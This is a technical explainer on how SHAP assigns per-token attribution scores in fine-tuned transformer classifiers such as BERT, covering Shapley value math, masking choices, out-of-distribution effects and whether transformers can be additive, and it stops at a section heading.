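# What SHAP token scores leave out in fine-tuned transformers, and how they serve as a baseline for layer-based explanations

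## What is an output-only token attribution?

SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) explains individual predictions of a machine-learning model. A text classifier, for example, assigns a label such as "positive" or "negative" to a piece of writing. SHAP gives each word or word fragment in the text one number, which measures how far it moved the classifier towards or away from the label. SHAP computes these numbers by running the classifier many times with different parts of the text hidden and recording how its output changes. Much of the method's appeal is that it doesn't need access to the model's internals.

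The main complaint against SHAP is that it is output-only. Most current text classifiers are transformers, neural networks that process a text through a stack of layers, and newer explanation methods follow a prediction through that stack. Papers on these methods often justify the extra work by what SHAP supposedly misses. *Integration of Explainable AI Techniques with Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability* (Thogesan, Nugaliyadde and Wong, 2025) calls SHAP scores a "static view" that cannot capture context, transitions or relationships between phrases. This criticism is partly correct, but part of it seems to rest on a misunderstanding of what happens inside the classifier when SHAP hides a word. Separating the two parts requires a fairly exact picture of the classifier.

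### One sentence through the classifier

BERT, a transformer that Google researchers released in 2018, is the standard example. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast classifiers, describes the same design. In pretraining, the network learns from books and Wikipedia to fill in missing words and to tell whether one sentence follows another. In fine-tuning, developers add a small output layer for their task and adjust all the network's parameters on labelled examples. For sentiment, the examples often come from SST-2, which has about 67,000 training sentences from film reviews. *BERT* (2018), the paper that introduced the model, reports that the smaller version, with 110 million parameters, labels 93.5% of the SST-2 test sentences correctly.

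Thogesan and colleagues work through one sentence from this collection: "neither parker nor donovan is a typical romantic lead ...". Most people would read it as praise with a reservation.

A tokenizer first splits the sentence into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000. It keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) gives the example of "scrolling", which becomes "scroll" and "##ing". Similarly, "quirky" becomes "qui" and "rky". Punctuation marks are also tokens, and the tokenizer adds a special classification token, CLS, at the start and a separator at the end. If no other word splits, the sentence takes up 25 positions.

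Each token then becomes a vector of 768 numbers, its embedding. This is the sum of one vector for the token, one for its position and one for the segment it belongs to (the last matters only when the input is a pair of texts). The token vector for "romantic" is the same in every review, and only the layers add information about the words around it.

There are twelve layers, each with two parts. The first is attention, which moves information between positions. From the vector at each position $i$, an attention head computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, using matrices that it learned in training. Its output at position $i$ is a weighted average of the values at all positions:

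$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{8},\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}},\qquad u_i=\sum_j w_{ij}v_j$$

The 8 is the square root of 64, the length of the query and key vectors. The weights $w_{ij}$ for any one position sum to 1, and every layer has twelve such heads. Attention connects distant tokens in as few steps as neighbours, so a single layer links "but" and "formula" directly even though they are eleven tokens apart. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, gives this as a reason for the design, because in the older recurrent networks the number of steps grows with the distance.

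The second part of a layer is a feed-forward block, a small network that transforms what attention has gathered at each position, without using the other positions. Both parts add their result to the vector already at the position, which is called a residual connection, and BERT rescales the sum after each addition. So the vector at "romantic" after layer five is its embedding plus ten additions, rescaled after each one. The vector at position $i$ after layer $l$ is called a hidden state, written $h_i^{(l)}$.

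After layer twelve, the output layer takes the hidden state at CLS and nothing else. It computes one number per class, a logit. With two classes, the difference between the logits is the log odds, which Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, write as

$$F(x)=\log\frac{p(\text{positive}\mid x)}{p(\text{negative}\mid x)}$$

An attribution explains a class score, such as log odds of 3 for "positive", which correspond to a probability of about 95%.

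CLS enters the network with the same embedding for every review, so anything about the film that affects the class score must reach the CLS position through attention. Some researchers consider this a bottleneck. *MaxPoolBERT* (2025) tests classifiers that also draw on other layers and tokens, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* cites evidence that these hold useful information which the final CLS state discards. Information can therefore be present in a hidden state without influencing the prediction, so finding traces of sarcasm in layer six does not by itself show that the classifier uses them.

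### Scores from inputs and outputs

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define attribution narrowly, as splitting a single prediction into contributions from its input features. When the features are tokens, the result is a token attribution: a list $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n$ with one score per input token. In many methods the sign separates tokens that pushed the prediction up from tokens that pushed it down, a distinction that *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) builds into its definition. Many methods also satisfy completeness,

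$$\sum_i \phi_i = F(x)-F(x')$$

where $x'$ is a reference input, for instance the sentence with every token hidden. Mosca, Szigeti and colleagues (2022), in *SHAP-Based Explanation Methods*, sketch a small case. For "Sorry! I wish that went better" the reference score is 0.5 and the model's output is 0.29, so the scores of the six words must sum to −0.21.

An attribution is output-only if computing it takes nothing but inputs and outputs. *QUACKIE* (2020), a benchmark for explanation methods, draws the line in the same place. Its black-box methods may use the model's output probabilities but not its internals, whereas its white-box methods have full access, gradients included. (A gradient measures how fast the output changes with a small change in some input or internal value.)

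A method can return one score per token and still need access to the model's internals. Gradient methods can return such scores, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) groups them with SHAP under "input attribution", but computing a gradient requires the weights of every layer. SHAP itself has versions that differ in the access they need. The original paper, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), includes both Kernel SHAP, which works on any model using only its inputs and outputs, and Deep SHAP, which uses the structure of a neural network. The output-only version is a common choice for fine-tuned text classifiers. *From TF-IDF to Transformers* (2026), a comparison of sentiment models, uses it by masking parts of the sentence, running the model again, and computing a score for each token.

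An output-only attribution still depends on every layer. Hiding "typical" by replacing it with a neutral symbol changes the embedding at that position. In layer one, every position that gave weight to "typical" now receives a different average, and because the weights sum to 1, the weights on the remaining words shift as well. Layer two starts from these altered vectors, and so on up to the CLS state after layer twelve. The change in the class score is the net effect of the whole stack, including whatever the network does with "typical romantic lead" as a phrase. SHAP repeats this with many different sets of hidden tokens, and every run goes through all twelve layers, but the method doesn't record where in the stack the change took place.

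*From TF-IDF to Transformers* also applies SHAP to a linear classifier, which ignores context. A word's score there is its weight in the text multiplied by a fixed coefficient, so "boring" pushes the prediction towards "negative" whatever words surround it. This happens because the model is linear, and SHAP applied to BERT can give "romantic" a high score in one review and a low one in another.

SHAP is "static" only in the sense that it returns a single list of scores for the whole computation, with no separate list for each layer. Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) put this criticism more carefully than most in *LIG*. They write that methods such as SHAP cover the route from input to output and do not directly describe the flow inside a layer, and this is true by construction. Thogesan and colleagues infer from the lack of layer-by-layer scores that SHAP cannot capture context, which does not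 follow. A list of token scores may well represent context badly, but that might be because each token gets only one number, or because masking produces strange texts. A method that uses hidden states can have both problems too, because looking inside the model directly solves only the problems that come from seeing just inputs and outputs.

### What layer-based explanations are about

A layer-based explanation uses the model's hidden states or weights, layer by layer. The label covers methods that answer quite different questions.

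Some methods measure how much the hidden state at a given position matters to the class score. For example, one can replace the vector at "but" after layer six with a neutral vector and see how far the class score moves. Doing this at every position in the example sentence, for the embeddings and all twelve layers, gives 13 × 25 = 325 scores. These are scores for vectors, and by layer six the vector at "but" contains information from the entire sentence. After layer twelve, every position except CLS scores exactly zero because the output layer takes only the CLS state. A zero there does not show that "charm" had no effect.

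Others ask how relevance flows between layers and back to the input. A typical procedure starts from the class score, divides it among the hidden states of the last layer, divides those shares among the states of the layer before, and continues down to the embeddings. Suzuki and colleagues study a local version, measuring how much the vector at each position before a layer contributes to the vector at each position after it. A 25-position input therefore has 625 scores per layer, before any breakdown by attention head. Their calculation doesn't involve a class, because they measure the size of the change in the hidden state itself. A strong link between "typical" and "lead" could therefore reflect grammar and have no bearing on sentiment.

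A flow method that traces back to the input produces one score per token. These scores are also a token attribution, though computing them requires more access to the model. They can be compared directly with SHAP scores because both methods are used to answer the same question about the same words.

Another question is how many layers it takes before the prediction becomes readable. Residual connections make this a natural question because each layer adds to a running sum. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) describes how, in models that generate text, one can pass an intermediate component's contribution straight through the final output step to see which words it promotes. With BERT, one could apply the output layer to the CLS state after each of the twelve layers and plot the class scores. The curve shows at which layer the prediction becomes "positive", but not which words led to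 it. However, fine-tuning fits the output layer to the states of layer twelve, so an unclear result at layer four may mean that the network has not yet computed the class, or only that the information is in a form the output layer does not suit. BERT also rescales after every addition, which makes the running sum a less exact description than it is for the models that *Layer-wise Target Propagation* treats, which normalise before each block.

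SHAP scores computed at the output do not map the flow of information through the model or give a curve across its layers. Such a map or curve measures something else, so it cannot show that the SHAP scores are wrong.

### Two meanings of "baseline"

The literature uses "baseline" for two unrelated things. In the mathematics of attribution, it means the neutral input from which attribution is measured, $x'$ in the completeness equation, and "reference input" is a clearer name for it. Sarpong and Commey list common choices: a vector of zeros, the average input, a sample from the training data, or something suited to the medium, such as a blurred image. When Suzuki and colleagues checked whether their scores for the parts of a layer agreed with their scores for the whole layer, the reference they chose for attention had the largest effect on the result.

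In an experiment, a baseline is the existing method that a new one has to beat, called the "comparison baseline" here. Thogesan and colleagues use "baseline" first for the starting point of a gradient method and later for SHAP applied to BERT's output. SHAP also has a "base value", which is the score at the reference input. Lundberg and Lee define it as the model's expected output when no feature is known. With masked text, it is in practice the class score of a fully masked sentence.

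### Why the comparison is usually with SHAP

Part of the answer is that SHAP is widely used. Mosca and colleagues, who report that many regard it as a gold standard, counted 118 papers citing Lundberg and Lee in 2018 and about 3,200 in 2021. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found SHAP in 17 studies and the next most common method, Grad-CAM, which is for images, in 7. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) found SHAP in 39 of 56 scientific papers that used explainable AI, although "SHAP" was one of the search terms, which must have raised that share. SHAP is also easy to run with a free software library, and its output-only versions work on any classifier.

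The other part is a theorem. Lundberg and Lee showed that six earlier methods all produce additive scores of the same general form, and that only one set of such scores, the SHAP values, has all three of these properties: the scores add up to the model's output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The theorem assumes a given way of hiding a feature, but there are several ways to hide a word in text.

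## How does SHAP turn a prediction into one number per token?

SHAP's scores are Shapley values, or approximations of them. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced these values in 1953 as a fair way to divide the winnings of a game among players who earned them together. In a text classifier, the players are the tokens and the winnings are the class score. Suppose for now that there is only one way to hide a token. Every subset $S$ of the tokens then has its own class score $v(S)$: keep the tokens in $S$, hide the rest and run the classifier. For a text with $n$ tokens, which form the set $N$, the score of token $i$ is

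$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in the class score when token $i$ is revealed and the tokens in $S$ are already visible. The fraction is a weight, which Sarpong and Commey explain by imagining a fully hidden text whose tokens are revealed one at a time in random order. The weight is the probability that exactly the tokens in $S$ are revealed before token $i$. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in the class score when token $i$ is revealed, over all possible orders.

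In an invented example, the class score for the two-token text "not good" is 0 when both words are hidden, −0.5 for "not" alone, 2 for "good" alone and −1.5 for the full text. The two tokens can be revealed in only two orders.

| Order | Jump when "not" appears | Jump when "good" appears |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "good" | −0.5 − 0 = −0.5 | −1.5 − (−0.5) = −1.0 |
| "good", then "not" | −1.5 − 2 = −3.5 | 2 − 0 = +2.0 |
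| Average | −2.0 | +0.5 |

The SHAP score of +0.5 for "good" is the average of +2 and −1, and adding "good" never changes the classifier's output by 0.5. In the full text, "good" lowers the output, since hiding it alone would raise the output from −1.5 to −0.5. The +0.5 therefore means that "good" raises the output on average, even though it makes this review look more negative. The SHAP score still reflects context, because it would have been +2 if "good" had added 2 points whether or not "not" was visible, and the drop from +2 to +0.5 is entirely due to "not".

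*Using custom functions and tokenizers*, a notebook in SHAP's documentation, applies SHAP to a BERT model fine-tuned to recognise six emotions. For the text "i didnt feel humiliated", the model's log odds for "sadness" are 5.63, a probability of about 99.6%, compared with −1.84 when all the text is hidden. SHAP gives "humiliated" +6.54, "feel" +1.22, "i" −0.20 and "didnt" only −0.09. The classifier predicts "sadness" despite the negation, so the score near zero may correctly reflect that it largely ignores "didnt". The score could also be an average of positive and negative changes that cancel out. The scores alone cannot show which explanation is right, but running the classifier on "i feel humiliated" would help.

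### Why this average

The three properties in Lundberg and Lee's theorem single out the same formula as Shapley's original four requirements:

- **Efficiency:** this is another name for completeness.
- **Symmetry:** two tokens with the same effect in every context get the same score.
- **Dummy:** a token that never changes the class score gets zero.
- **Linearity:** if a class score is the sum of two others, so are its token scores.

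Linearity is handy for classifiers, because a token's score for the log odds is then the difference between its scores for the two logits.

Sarpong and Commey sketch the proof, which is short enough to work through for "not good". The four class scores break up into three pieces: −0.5 whenever "not" is visible, +2 whenever "good" is visible, and −3 whenever both are. By the dummy rule and efficiency, the −0.5 goes entirely to "not" and the +2 entirely to "good". The −3 depends equally on both words, so symmetry and efficiency split it into −1.5 each. By linearity, each word's shares add up, giving −2.0 for "not" and +0.5 for "good". Every set of subset scores breaks up like this in exactly one way, so the rules allow only one answer.

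The −3 is the interaction between the two words, which some other methods report separately. Symmetry seems the least natural of the rules for language. Most people would say that "not" reverses "good" and would assign the whole −3 to "not", but symmetry splits it equally because both words are equally necessary for the effect, which is the rule's only criterion. Asymmetric Shapley values, one of the variants that Mosca and colleagues review, relax symmetry so that users can build in assumptions about what causes what.

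### Avoiding millions of runs

The number of subsets doubles with each added token. The film review about Parker and Donovan has 23 tokens, excluding the two special ones, so the exact sum would take $2^{23}$ runs of the classifier, about 8.4 million. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at around 20 features.

One shortcut is to average over a random sample of orders. Kernel SHAP needs fewer runs because it estimates all the scores together. It builds on LIME, an earlier method that hides random parts of an input, records the classifier's outputs and fits a simple linear model to them. Let $z_i$ be 1 if token $i$ is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and let $|z|$ be the number of visible tokens. Kernel SHAP looks for the scores that minimise

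$$\sum_z \pi(z)\Bigl(v(z)-\phi_0-\sum_i\phi_i z_i\Bigr)^2,\qquad \pi(z)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|z|}\,|z|\,(n-|z|)}$$

LIME's designers chose its weights by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee proved that with the weights $\pi(z)$, the coefficients of the best-fitting linear model are exactly the Shapley values. The weight is infinite for the fully hidden and the fully visible text, so the linear model has to match the predictions for both perfectly, which gives efficiency.

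For "not good", $\phi_0$ is 0 and the two scores must sum to −1.5. The two remaining data points, −0.5 for "not" alone and 2 for "good" alone, have equal weight. The best fit is again −2.0 for "not" and +0.5 for "good", which misses each point by 1.5. A sum of separate word effects cannot reproduce all four class scores because this classifier is not additive. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) describes Shapley values as the additive model that best summarises a game that need not be additive.

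For a long text, Kernel SHAP can use only a sample of the subsets, so its scores are noisy. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that sampled scores for text classifiers depend strongly on the random seed. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) describes a related sampling method as relatively robust, but it seems to rely on averages over many texts, which can stay stable even when the scores for a single text vary between runs. It is therefore probably best to compute an explanation more than once before relying on it.

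The SHAP library also has a much faster method for text, the partition explainer. It arranges the tokens in a tree by splitting the text into two spans, then splitting each span in two until only single tokens remain. Suppose the review splits at the comma into A ("neither parker nor … lead") and B ("but they bring …"). The explainer can compute Shapley values for A and B, as if they were two tokens, from four runs, with neither span visible, only A, only B, and both. It then divides A's credit between A's two halves. During this step, B is either completely visible or completely hidden, so the explainer never tests "romantic" with "charm" as the only visible word from B. According to SHAP's documentation, the number of runs grows with the square of the text length if the tree is balanced. For 23 tokens, that means hundreds of runs.

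The results are Owen values, a version of Shapley values for players who belong to groups. They still sum to the correct total, and for a linear model they equal the Shapley values, but in general they differ and depend on the tree. Papers often don't mention this difference. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a study of phishing detectors, defines its scores as averages over all possible token coalitions but computes them with the partition explainer. When the number of runs is limited, the method often leaves credit on a whole span without dividing it further, according to the SHAP notebook *Partition explainer*. Neighbouring words with equal scores may therefore not have had equal effects.

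### What replaces a hidden word

In Lundberg and Lee's definition, $v(S)$ is the classifier's average output over all inputs that agree with the visible features. For text, computing this average would require knowing which other words could have appeared around "good", and how often. According to SHAP's documentation, its text masker does no averaging and instead replaces hidden tokens with the tokenizer's mask token, or "..." if there isn't one. It can also replace a whole run of hidden tokens with one mask, which would explain why three texts of very different lengths in the emotion notebook all have the same base value, −1.84.

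Other researchers use other substitutes, and each one changes the comparison behind the score.

| Way of hiding "not" in "not good" | What the classifier receives | What the score compares |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "good" | the text with and without the word |
| Mask token | "(mask) good" | this word and an unknown word |
| Padding token | "(padding) good" | this word and filler that normally only evens out text lengths |
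| Random word | "tuesday good" | this word and an arbitrary one |
| Word from a language model | "very good" | this word and what usually stands there |

The mask token may not hide a word completely. BERT was pretrained to predict masked words, so when a mask token replaces "stone" in "stepping stone", the hidden state at that position may still contain much of what "stone" would have contributed. Deleting a token instead shifts every later token one position earlier.

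The scores for "not good" depend on the reference input. With the empty text used earlier, "not" gets −2.0 and "good" gets +0.5. If the reference is "good" instead, only "not" differs, so it gets the whole difference of −3.5 and "good" gets zero. Both sets of scores are correct for their own comparison.

In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo (2026) write the reference text themselves. They explain how FinBERT, a version of BERT for financial text, scores the sentence "The company reported strong earnings for this quarter". Their reference is "The company reported financial statement for this year". On a scale from −1 to 1, FinBERT gives the sentence 0.94 and the reference −0.04. Of the 0.98 difference, "strong" receives 0.95, "earnings" 0.05 and "for this quarter" −0.02. The result is easy to understand because the comparison is realistic, but someone has to write a suitable reference for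 each kind of sentence. Chen and Guo also prove that a word cannot get a negative attribution if it never lowers the score, whatever the rest of the text. "Good" in "not good" doesn't meet that condition, so the theorem doesn't rule out a negative attribution for it.

### Texts unlike the training data

Shapley values give equal total weight to every possible number of visible tokens. When a token is revealed, half of the others are still hidden on average. Most of the runs behind a SHAP score therefore use badly damaged texts, unlike the complete sentences the classifier was fine-tuned on.

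*Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) measured how much accuracy BERT classifiers lose when tokens are deleted. Deleting one token lowered accuracy by 3.5 percentage points on film reviews, 4.9 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, and 1.1 on questions about longer passages. LIME deletes about half the tokens, and on its masked texts accuracy fell by 16, 26 and 18 points on the same three tasks. Some of this drop is expected because a review with half its words missing contains less evidence. We can't tell from the drop alone how much comes from lost information and how much from the text being unnatural.

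Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept that replacing tokens is what changes a given classifier's output, even when the resulting input is strange. They object to such inputs because people expect an explanation to reflect what the classifier learned from its data. They imagine a BERT model fine-tuned to label single words as positive or negative. To explain a prediction, one compares the output for the word with the output for a lone mask token. The mask token never occurred in the fine-tuning data, so the output for it depends largely on things like the random starting weights. Two equally accurate classifiers could then give the same word different scores for reasons unrelated to the word.

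Hase and colleagues also tested five ways of hiding tokens. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a close relative, ten times each on two datasets and hid 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random. Accuracy held up best when they used the mask token or stopped all other positions from attending to the hidden ones. Replacing embeddings with zeros gave accuracy up to 10.5 points lower than the mask token for BERT on film reviews, and deleting tokens gave accuracy up to 4.7 points lower than blocking attention for RoBERTa. Substitutes from a language model were regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. This may have little to do with how unusual the altered text is, because even a fluent substitute can turn a good review into a bad one.

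In their most informative experiment, they changed the training by adding a copy of every example in a batch, with the same label but most of its tokens hidden. On masked texts, the resulting BERT models were up to 22.9 points more accurate than ordinary ones, and the differences between ways of hiding tokens almost disappeared. Both kinds of model saw equally little text, so a good part of the ordinary models' lost accuracy must come from unfamiliar input. The extra training lowered accuracy on complete texts by only 0.7 points, averaged over six datasets. But it produces a different classifier, so it helps developers who can deploy the retrained model, not an auditor who has to explain an existing one.

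Researchers still disagree about how serious this is. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) treats methods that hide tokens as invalid unless the model was trained on masked texts. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) holds that a mask token removes a word's meaning without such artefacts. Hase and colleagues' results make the second position hard to defend for fine-tuned classifiers. The mask token was among the best options they tested, but models still handled it much better after training on masked texts.

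More natural substitutes can fail badly when a method hides one word at a time. Pham and colleagues examined a method that does this, lets BERT suggest replacements and averages the classifier's output over them. In "stepping stone", BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 98%, so the method mostly replaces the word with itself and gives it a score near zero. The scores of such words stayed near zero even after the researchers randomised the classifier's final layer. The problem affects many words, since BERT guessed the hidden word correctly 49% to 65% of the time, depending on the dataset. Pham and colleagues found no evidence that the method beats simply deleting single words. When they used BERT to fill in the many gaps that LIME leaves, the explanations improved slightly on tests that retrain the classifier, but did not agree better with the words that people had marked as important.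 Natural substitutes may therefore be more useful for SHAP, which also hides many words at once, than for methods that hide only one.

### Scoring whole words and phrases

BERT's tokens are often fragments, and a score for "rky" is of little use to anyone. Kokalj, Škrlj and colleagues (2021), in *BERT meets Shapley*, presented TransSHAP, which makes Kernel SHAP work with whole words. It has five steps:

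1. Split the text into words, emojis and some punctuation marks.
2. Give each distinct item a number, so that the text becomes a row in a table, the format that Kernel SHAP expects.
3. Let Kernel SHAP create altered versions of the row, in which other words replace some of the originals.
4. Turn each altered row back into words, and only then apply BERT's tokenizer, which splits them into fragments.
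5. Run the classifier on the results and pass its probabilities back to Kernel SHAP, which computes one score per word.

The tokenizer runs after words are masked, so BERT receives either both fragments of "quirky" ("qui" and "rky") or neither. A common alternative is to score the fragments separately and add the scores. This can give a different number because it includes runs where BERT receives only one of the fragments.

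Kokalj and colleagues demonstrated TransSHAP on a tweet classifier with 66.6% accuracy. They acknowledge that TransSHAP's replacement words are random and can make a text ungrammatical or meaningless, so the problem of unnatural inputs is severe for this method.

The TransSHAP evaluation was a survey of 38 people, mostly researchers and doctoral students, who looked at one example as displayed by LIME, SHAP and TransSHAP. The standard SHAP display shows the strongest words as arrows, while TransSHAP draws a bar for each word in sentence order. Overall, 54.3% preferred LIME's display, 40.0% TransSHAP's and 5.7% SHAP's. TransSHAP's layout had the highest average rating, 3.66 out of 5, against 3.13 for LIME and 2.42 for SHAP. Since the TransSHAP and SHAP displays both show SHAP values, the large gap between their ratings reflects how the values are drawn. The survey did not test faithfulness,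 so it is not evidence that TransSHAP describes the classifier more accurately than the other methods.

SHAP can also hide and score entire phrases. *GrammarSHAP* (Mosca, Demitürk and colleagues, 2022) uses a parser to find the grammatical units of a sentence, from single words up to the whole sentence, and runs Kernel SHAP at each level with the units as players. As a unit, "not good" gets a single score of −1.5, which avoids the awkward +0.5 for "good". An early version, which replaced hidden tokens with tokens from other texts, gave high scores to the separator token because a separator in the middle of a sentence made the text look shorter. Switching to mask tokens solved this and made the method 60 times faster. On a laptop, an explanation took about 3 minutes on average, compared with 2 seconds for the partition explainer and an hour for Kernel SHAP with word scores added up into phrases.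 The only evidence that the explanations are better is a few examples that the researchers judged by eye.

### What audits have found

SHAP can reveal patterns in a classifier's behavior that its accuracy does not. In *Explaining News Bias Detection*, Ghosh (2025) compared two fine-tuned transformers that flag biased sentences in news articles. The more accurate model (85%) wrongly flags 15.6% of neutral sentences, while the other (82%) wrongly flags only 5.7%. Ghosh computed SHAP scores for about 200 sentences per model. In the model with more false alarms, the scores were larger on average for false alarms than for correct detections, and most of the top words in both were evaluative or emotional. This model appears to treat strong language as bias even when the article is only reporting. In the other model, the scores were smaller on average for false alarms. The comparison is suggestive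 at best because it includes only 37 false alarms from one model and 12 from the other.

The same word could also get quite different scores. In the first model, "illegal" averaged 0.35 in correct detections and 0.14 in false alarms, which a fixed weight per word could not produce. Ghosh noticed that many of the top words in false alarms had negative scores although the model was confident that the sentences were biased, and suspects that the cause is interactions or context that word scores cannot capture. A simpler explanation is that many small positive scores, or a high base value for the masked text, could have outweighed the negative words, because the scores and the base value always add up to the predicted probability.

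*Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) used SHAP scores to revise a classifier that predicts from clinical notes whether a patient is about to leave hospital. The classifier is based on a version of BERT for medical text. The researchers had already filtered the notes by time to keep the answer out of them, but SHAP still gave some of the highest scores to "discharge", "dc" and phrases about an imminent release. This suggests that staff had often written the decision down before the patient left. After the researchers masked these words and retrained the model, it made fewer extreme predictions and its probabilities matched the actual outcomes better. They caution that less obvious hints may remain in the notes.

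## Can one score per token represent context?

SHAP gave "not" a score of −2.0 and "good" a score of +0.5 for an invented classifier in which "not" reverses "good". It would give the same scores for an additive classifier that adds −2.0 whenever "not" is visible and 0.5 whenever "good" is visible, regardless of the other word.

| Visible words | Class score, reversing classifier | Class score, additive classifier |
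|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| "not" | −0.5 | −2.0 |
| "good" | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| "not good" | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| **SHAP scores** | −2.0 and +0.5 | −2.0 and +0.5 |
| **Interaction** | −3 | 0 |

The two classifiers have identical SHAP scores, but deleting "good" raises the reversing classifier's output from −1.5 to −0.5 and lowers the additive classifier's from −1.5 to −2.0. Someone who sees only the scores can't tell whether deleting the word will raise or lower the output.

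Many classifiers with different interactions have these same SHAP scores. For any number $c$, a classifier that outputs $-2-c/2$ for "not", $0.5-c/2$ for "good" and −1.5 for both has these scores and an interaction of $c$. SHAP loses more information on longer texts. For the review about Parker and Donovan, it condenses millions of subset scores into 23 token scores and a base value.

SHAP scores reflect context but don't show whether it mattered. Comparing a word's scores across many texts can hint at whether it did, as with "illegal" in Ghosh's study of news articles, but a single explanation can't.

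### Why transformers are not additive

This would matter little if fine-tuned classifiers were close to additive, but Leemann and colleagues argue that transformers can't be. Their argument starts with a text that repeats one word.

Suppose a one-layer transformer reads "perfect perfect perfect". All three tokens have the same key, so an attention head gives each a weight of 1/3, and all three have the same value vector $v$. The weighted average is $v$, the same as for a single "perfect". The rest of the network receives the same input however many times the word is repeated, so the class score never changes. An additive model would have to add the word's weight for every repeat.

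The theorem covers every additive model in which at least one word has a nonzero weight somewhere after the first position, even if the weights depend on position. No setting of the transformer's parameters reproduces such a model on all texts up to a given length. The only additive models the theorem doesn't cover are constants and those that depend on the first token alone. Adding layers doesn't help, because after the first layer every position in the repeated text holds the same vector, regardless of the text's length, and the same is true after each later layer.

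The proof omits position embeddings and treats CLS as an ordinary token, and both simplifications matter. Position embeddings give the two tokens in "perfect perfect" different vectors. CLS also has a different vector from "perfect", so including it changes the average. If attention is spread evenly over CLS and the words, CLS gets half the weight with one "perfect" and a third with two, so the average depends on length. Leemann and colleagues reply to the point about position embeddings that, to behave additively, the network would have to undo the normalisation of the attention weights for every possible text, and there are far more texts than a network of BERT's size could handle. This is a reasonable argument that additive behaviour is unlikely, but it doesn't extend the theorem to BERT.

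The evidence for real models therefore comes from experiments, which Leemann and colleagues ran with position embeddings and CLS in place. They gave each word in a ten-word vocabulary a fixed weight, such as 1.5 for "perfect" and −1.0 for "bad", and generated texts of about 15 words whose labels depended on the sum of the weights. Simple networks without attention learned the rule fairly well. BERT, its smaller version DistilBERT, and GPT-2 gave almost the same output no matter how many times "perfect" was repeated, and changing the number of layers didn't help.

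The training texts would rarely have consisted of one repeated word, so that test alone might only show that the transformers extrapolate poorly. But additive models also fitted the transformers' outputs badly on ordinary new texts. For BERT, the mean squared error of a linear fit was between 0.26 and 0.51, depending on the number of layers.

The outputs of one four-layer BERT make the conflict easy to see:

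| Text | Class score |
|---|---|
| "perfect" | 2.5 |
| "perfect perfect" | 2.5 |
| "worst" | −2.6 |
| "worst worst" | −2.5 |
| "worst perfect" | 0.0 |

An additive model has to give "perfect" a weight of 0 in second position, because adding a second "perfect" after the first doesn't change the output. It then predicts −2.6 for "worst perfect", but the actual output is 0.0.

### Two scores per token

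Leemann and colleagues propose a replacement for additive scores, the Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model, or SLALOM. It gives each token a value $v$ and an importance $s$, and combines them in the way a single attention step would:

$$F(t)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,v(t_i),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}$$

A token's value is the log odds when it stands alone, and its importance determines how much weight it gets relative to the other tokens. With values of 2.5 for "perfect" and −2.6 for "worst", and equal importance, SLALOM predicts −0.05 for "worst perfect". In a real film review, "the" had a positive value but very low importance, so almost any other word could outweigh it.

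In principle, a few runs of the classifier are enough to find both numbers. Running each word alone gives its value. Running a pair then gives the share of the weight that goes to the first word:

$$\alpha_a=\frac{F(ab)-F(b)}{F(a)-F(b)}$$

For "worst perfect" this is (0.0 − 2.5)/(−2.6 − 2.5), or 49%. The shortcut is numerically unstable, so in practice Leemann and colleagues fit SLALOM to thousands of runs.

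The same calculation fails for "not good". It gives "not" a share of (−1.5 − 2)/(−0.5 − 2), or 140%, which is impossible because a weighted average of −0.5 and 2 can't be as low as −1.5. SLALOM can represent the relative weights of words such as "worst" and "perfect", but not how one word reverses the effect of another. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover the meaning of phrases and clauses.

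One score per token still predicts the effects of small edits well. Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random tokens from texts and used different explanations to predict how a sentiment classifier's output would change. The more accurate of two SLALOM versions had up to 70% less squared error than the best competing method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces the class score back through the network's layers. LRP's errors were close to those of LIME and Kernel SHAP, and Leemann and colleagues suggest that this accuracy may be about the best any additive list of scores can achieve.

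LRP uses the model's internals and returns one score per token, while SLALOM uses only inputs and outputs and returns two. On this test, the second score helped more than access to the layers, which bears directly on the complaint about SHAP. The comparison with SHAP is harder to interpret, because Leemann and colleagues fitted this version of SLALOM to texts with up to five tokens removed, much like the test texts, whereas Kernel SHAP also uses texts with most words hidden. SLALOM's advantage over SHAP was also limited to predicting the size of a change, and SHAP did about as well when only the ranking of the tokens counted.

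### Does the theorem undermine SHAP?

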